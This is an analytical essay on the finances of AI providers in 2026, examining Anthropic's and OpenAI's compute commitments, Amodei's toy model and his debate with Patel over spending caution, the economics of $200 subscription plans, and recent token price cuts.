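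People outside the AI companies might not notice the fastest kind of takeoff until late. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a view in which AI improves itself far beyond human ability within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries of inventions then arrive within months or even days. In the slower takeoff she describes, AI can't accelerate like this until robots and factories join the feedback loop, so the physical world starts to change before AI can do all of a scientist's work. Manufacturers might therefore see early signs of the slower takeoff.

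## What have providers bet on, and what if the gains come late?

AI providers have bet more on how quickly customers will buy AI than on how quickly it will improve. They have agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, more than their current sales could cover. They also sell flat-rate plans whose heaviest users consume tokens worth many times the monthly fee, and they have cut token prices sharply. These bets rely on different links between capability and revenue, and some are much easier to abandon than others.

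| Bet | What has to go right | What providers have said | What others have inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bought years ahead | Diffusion: paid use has to grow before the bills fall due | Anthropic says it must raise revenue rapidly to meet its commitments; OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue to triple in 2027 | Anthropic's plan relies on AI that improves itself |
| Flat-rate plans | Efficiency: heavy users have to become cheaper to serve, unless light users cover their cost | Anthropic says its plans don't suit some heavy uses | Providers accept losses on heavy users to win customers |
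| Low token prices | Efficiency and diffusion: costs have to fall, and customers have to buy many more tokens | Anthropic and OpenAI credit more efficient models | Providers are responding to each other and to cheap open-weight models |

All three need models that customers want, but none needs capability to rise by orders of magnitude within months. Anthropic came closest to betting openly on such a rise in the prospectus (S-1) it published in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

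### Why a one-year delay could bankrupt a company

It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a company has to order computing long before it knows how much it can sell. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei used round numbers to explain why this makes him cautious:

1. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year.
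2. Another year at that rate would take it to $100 billion by December 2026, and a second year would take it to $1 trillion.
3. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years.
4. If revenue then turned out to be only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

The table compares that order with one of $300 billion a year, a figure Amodei also mentioned. It shows the gap between revenue and the computing bill at the end of 2027, as an annual rate and excluding all other costs.

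| Revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap with a $1 trillion bill | Gap with a $300 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth each year) | None | None |
| $800 billion | $200 billion | None |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth each year) | $750 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion (a year late) | $900 billion | $200 billion |

In the last row, the forecast is wrong only about the date. If revenue then grew tenfold over the following year, the company would collect about $390 billion that year, which would cover the smaller bill but fall more than $600 billion short of the larger one.

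Anthropic's own growth shows how easily this could happen. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It rose 47% to $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Another quarter of 47% growth would bring annualised revenue to about $100 billion, the same level that tenfold annual growth would produce. But 47% a quarter is only about 4.6-fold a year, which would lead to $460 billion at the end of 2027 instead of $1 trillion. A single quarter is weak evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks growth has probably picked up since. Still, if Anthropic had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute in February, it would now have good reason to panic.

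A company with too much computing capacity could try to rent out its spare chips. That would work if it alone had misjudged demand. But if demand everywhere grew more slowly than expected, its rivals would have spare chips too, and rents would fall just when it needed the money.

Ordering too little computing is also costly, because customers who can't get enough may go to a competitor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what he expects, so actual growth should exceed the plan about nine times in ten. When demand exceeds the plan, the company has to find more chips at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and Rijo blames this for turning a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter into a $567 million loss. The loss did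 not threaten the company.

### Amodei's toy model

Amodei also gave Patel a simple model of an AI company's yearly accounts. The company spends $100 billion on computing, half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, so its profit is $50 billion.

The company has to commit to the $100 billion before it knows what demand will be, and demand then determines how it divides the chips between research and customers. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises and fewer chips are left for research, while lower demand has the opposite effect. Amodei therefore sees profit in this industry largely as a sign that a company underestimated demand.

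The first four rows below follow from his numbers. The last two add a change in efficiency and price.

| What happens | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is as expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion profit |
| Demand is 40% higher | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion profit |
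| Demand is a third lower | $33 billion | $67 billion | $100 billion | None |
| Demand is half as high | $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion loss |
| Efficiency rises tenfold, prices fall tenfold, use rises tenfold | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion profit |
| Efficiency rises tenfold, prices fall tenfold, use triples | $15 billion | $85 billion | $45 billion | $55 billion loss |

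In the last row, AI is ten times cheaper and customers use three times as much of it. The company still loses $55 billion, because better efficiency doesn't reduce a bill it has already agreed to pay. It could use the spare chips for research, where they would now do ten times as much work, but this wouldn't pay the current year's bill. A rapid gain in efficiency could therefore be worse for a provider than no gain if customers are slow to use more AI.

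Prices need not fall that far. Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, in which three or four companies earn reasonable profits because hardly anyone else can afford to compete. Patel objected that there were already three leading AI companies and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model can pay for itself while the company loses money. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made a $2 billion profit, but if the company also spends $10 billion this year to train its successor, the company loses $7 billion for the year.

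Patel also pointed out that advances in AI research spread between companies unusually quickly, which makes a lead hard to keep. Amodei accepted that profits might disappear if AI could build new AI models itself and that ability spread through the economy. His comparison with cloud computing is therefore least reliable in a takeoff.

Anthropic's actual finances are more lopsided than those of Amodei's toy company. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, and earned $16.28 billion. Serving customers thus accounted for only about a fifth of this spending, but customers paid nearly seven dollars for each dollar it cost to serve them, compared with three dollars at the toy company.

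### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution was inconsistent with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. If Amodei believed this, Patel argued, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest. The geniuses could do AI research if customers were slow to hire them, and a rival that spent $1 trillion a year would have an advantage over one that spent $300 billion. To Patel, Amodei seemed to be spending more like someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away.

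Amodei replied that the AI industry as a whole was already building on the scale Patel wanted. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He also said nobody could supply $10 trillion of computing by mid-2027, and that a rival that bought too much might go bankrupt before it could use its advantage.

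Patel is right that confidence in capability can't by itself justify the caution. Amodei's position makes sense only because he is much less sure how soon the revenue would follow, with guesses ranging from one year to five. With a range that wide, the average outcome is a poor guide. Suppose there is an 80% chance that revenue arrives on time and a 20% chance that it comes a year late. A very large order might have the higher expected profit, but a company that placed it would have a 20% chance of going bankrupt before the revenue came.

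Patel has the stronger argument on another point. Amodei said research has diminishing returns, so raising its share of computing from 50% to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large and only slightly better. That describes how AI companies train models today, but the returns might be far higher if the extra chips could run genius-level AIs that improved the next generation of AI.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

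Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. An amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, EconoTimes reports. The payments are spread out to 2045, which makes the total more manageable. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About $381 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year.

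Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing, but far less than tenfold growth would pay for what it has already ordered. Its bills will be higher than that, though, because it would need more computing to serve the extra customers. It also has little assurance that its current customers will stay. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It now offers cheaper tokens to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years, which shifts some of the risk to them.

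OpenAI has less revenue and more to pay in the next few years. Long (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, puts OpenAI's commitments to cloud providers at $665 billion at the end of 2025, mostly off its balance sheet. Stan (2026) reports that the company's estimate of its computing bill rose from $600 billion to $856 billion between two investor presentations five months apart. Radar Digital (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, and gives a figure of $750 billion through 2030. The totals may differ partly because some count signed contracts and others count planned spending.

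The table uses the $750 billion figure. The OpenAI results and both fundraising figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Computing commitments to the end of 2030 | $750 billion | $451.6 billion |
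| Commitments as a multiple of annualised revenue | 19 | 7 |
| Latest fundraising | Still trying to raise $20 billion | Raised more than $100 billion in November |

OpenAI spent $34 billion and earned $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the year's cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income, at $45 billion, about 80% above forecast. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Long reports that its earlier forecasts were $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027. The two-year total has therefore barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but much more of it falls in 2026.

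The 2027 forecast assumes that OpenAI's revenue triples, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. It had about $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. After the burn expected for the rest of the year, it would start 2027 with roughly $32 billion, plus anything it has raised since March. A year's delay in revenue would force it to raise a lot of money quickly or cut spending. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

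Amodei has explained publicly how he thinks about this risk. Outsiders know about OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks and investor presentations, so they can see how much growth it needs but have to guess how much it is counting on a takeoff.

The companies that own the data centres share the risk. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion. Both companies have large profits from other businesses, so they could survive a delay that would bankrupt a company selling only AI.

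The revenue growth required across the industry is large but not absurd. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thinks AI companies need close to $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to justify their data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $108 billion. To reach $2 trillion by themselves, they would have to increase that about 2.6-fold a year for three years. Both have recently grown faster than that, but from a much smaller base.

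### Do $200 plans lose money?

Providers usually show a flat-rate plan's allowance as a percentage meter, without saying how many tokens it contains. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the allowance by sending each model repeated prompts that used mostly one type of token and watching how far the meter moved. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) calls the plans "highly subsidized" and cites the firm's June finding that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens a month at list prices. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) gives a June figure of up to $14,000 for a $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI has since halved that plan's allowance.

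A plan's value depends on how it is used, because its meter weights models and types of token differently from the price list. The same subscription may be worth far more to a programmer running agents than to someone writing long reports.

These figures also don't show that a provider loses $7,800 a month on each subscriber. Most of the list price may be profit margin. Few customers use their full allowance, and many who do would buy far fewer tokens if they had to pay the list price.

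Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what subscribers actually cost to serve. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of the company's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. At those shares, subscriptions brought in about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and cost about $1 billion to serve. They would have lost money as a group only if they had taken up more than 68% of that computing. On the same assumptions, usage-based sales cost about 10 cents per dollar of revenue, so a subscriber who used $8,000 worth of tokens at list price might cost Anthropic around $800, which is four times the fee.

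The estimate combines shares from October with accounts from earlier in the year, and it leaves out research and staff costs. OpenAI's plans are more likely to lose money. It spent about 61 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter, according to Long. Subscriptions also make up a larger share of its sales.

Suppose, more pessimistically, that a heavy user of a $200 plan costs $2,000 a month to serve. The provider could wait for its costs to fall, but how long that takes depends on how fast the customer's use grows.

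| Yearly fall in cost per token | Yearly growth in use | Time until the customer costs $200 a month | Total loss on this customer by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 1 year | $7,000 |
| 3 times | None | 2.1 years | $14,600 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1.9 years | $13,300 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 5.7 years | $39,600 |
| 10 times | 10 times | Never | $21,600 a year, without end |
| 3 times | 3 times | Never | $21,600 a year, without end |

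If a tenfold fall in cost started a year late, the delay would add $21,600 to the loss, about three times the total loss in the first row. The provider might still make a profit if it had enough light users. With one subscriber who costs $2,000 a month and nineteen who cost $50 each, it would collect $4,000 in monthly fees and spend $2,950.

A provider also doesn't have to let use grow. It can shrink users' allowance or change what counts against it more easily than it can reduce its obligations to a data centre. The main drawback is lost goodwill. Megalaa and colleagues think OpenAI gained many users for its coding agent, Codex, partly by generously resetting their usage limits, and that this forced Anthropic to abandon several cuts it had intended to make to its own plans.

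### Usage-based billing and the price cuts

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, and began charging them by the token instead. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", Tangermann reports. Tangermann takes the change as a sign that years of artificially cheap AI were ending, but it could also reflect the limited capacity that Cherny mentioned. A company short of chips has reason to discourage heavy use even if every token it sells is profitable.

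When a provider charges by the token, the customer bears the risk of an unexpectedly large bill. By the first half of 2026, businesses that paid for what they used supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and some were alarmed by their bills. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* recommends charging for each completed task instead, to make bills easier to predict. The provider would then absorb the extra cost if a task took ten times as many tokens as expected. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that resistance to large bills could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals because it depends heavily on business customers.

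Then token prices fell, by up to 80% for one model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that providers had begun to charge the full cost of AI. Anthropic had plenty of room to cut prices. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was fourteen times as high as a year earlier, while its cost of serving tokens was only 2.35 times as high, so that cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. Anthropic's token sales as a whole therefore brought in far more than the tokens cost to serve, though this may not be true of every plan.

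Efficiency gains explain at least part of the price cuts. Woolf quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5.5 costs less because it takes less computing to run than Opus 5. OpenAI's cuts are harder to explain this way. It lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. If Luna had cost as much to serve, relative to its price, as OpenAI's products did on average in the first quarter, that cost would have had to fall by two thirds for the new price to cover it. The savings OpenAI has described are much smaller. Luna may have had an unusually high margin before the cut, OpenAI may have found savings it hasn't disclosed, or it may now be selling the model below cost.

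Competition was probably the other main cause. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a small open-weight model at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, a small fraction of Luna's launch price. In August, OpenAI also cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol by about 20%, but only for three months, so the cut looks more like a promotion than a lasting fall in costs. A month later, OpenAI announced a successor at half the discounted price.

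Winning customers is a good reason to offer generous subscriptions, since people get used to a product and its tools. It is a weaker reason to sell tokens below cost because, as Woolf points out, a developer can often switch models by changing one setting. Customers who came for a low price could leave as soon as it rose. To keep them, the provider would need a model so much better than its rivals' that they would pay the higher price, so its bet on low prices would also depend on capability.
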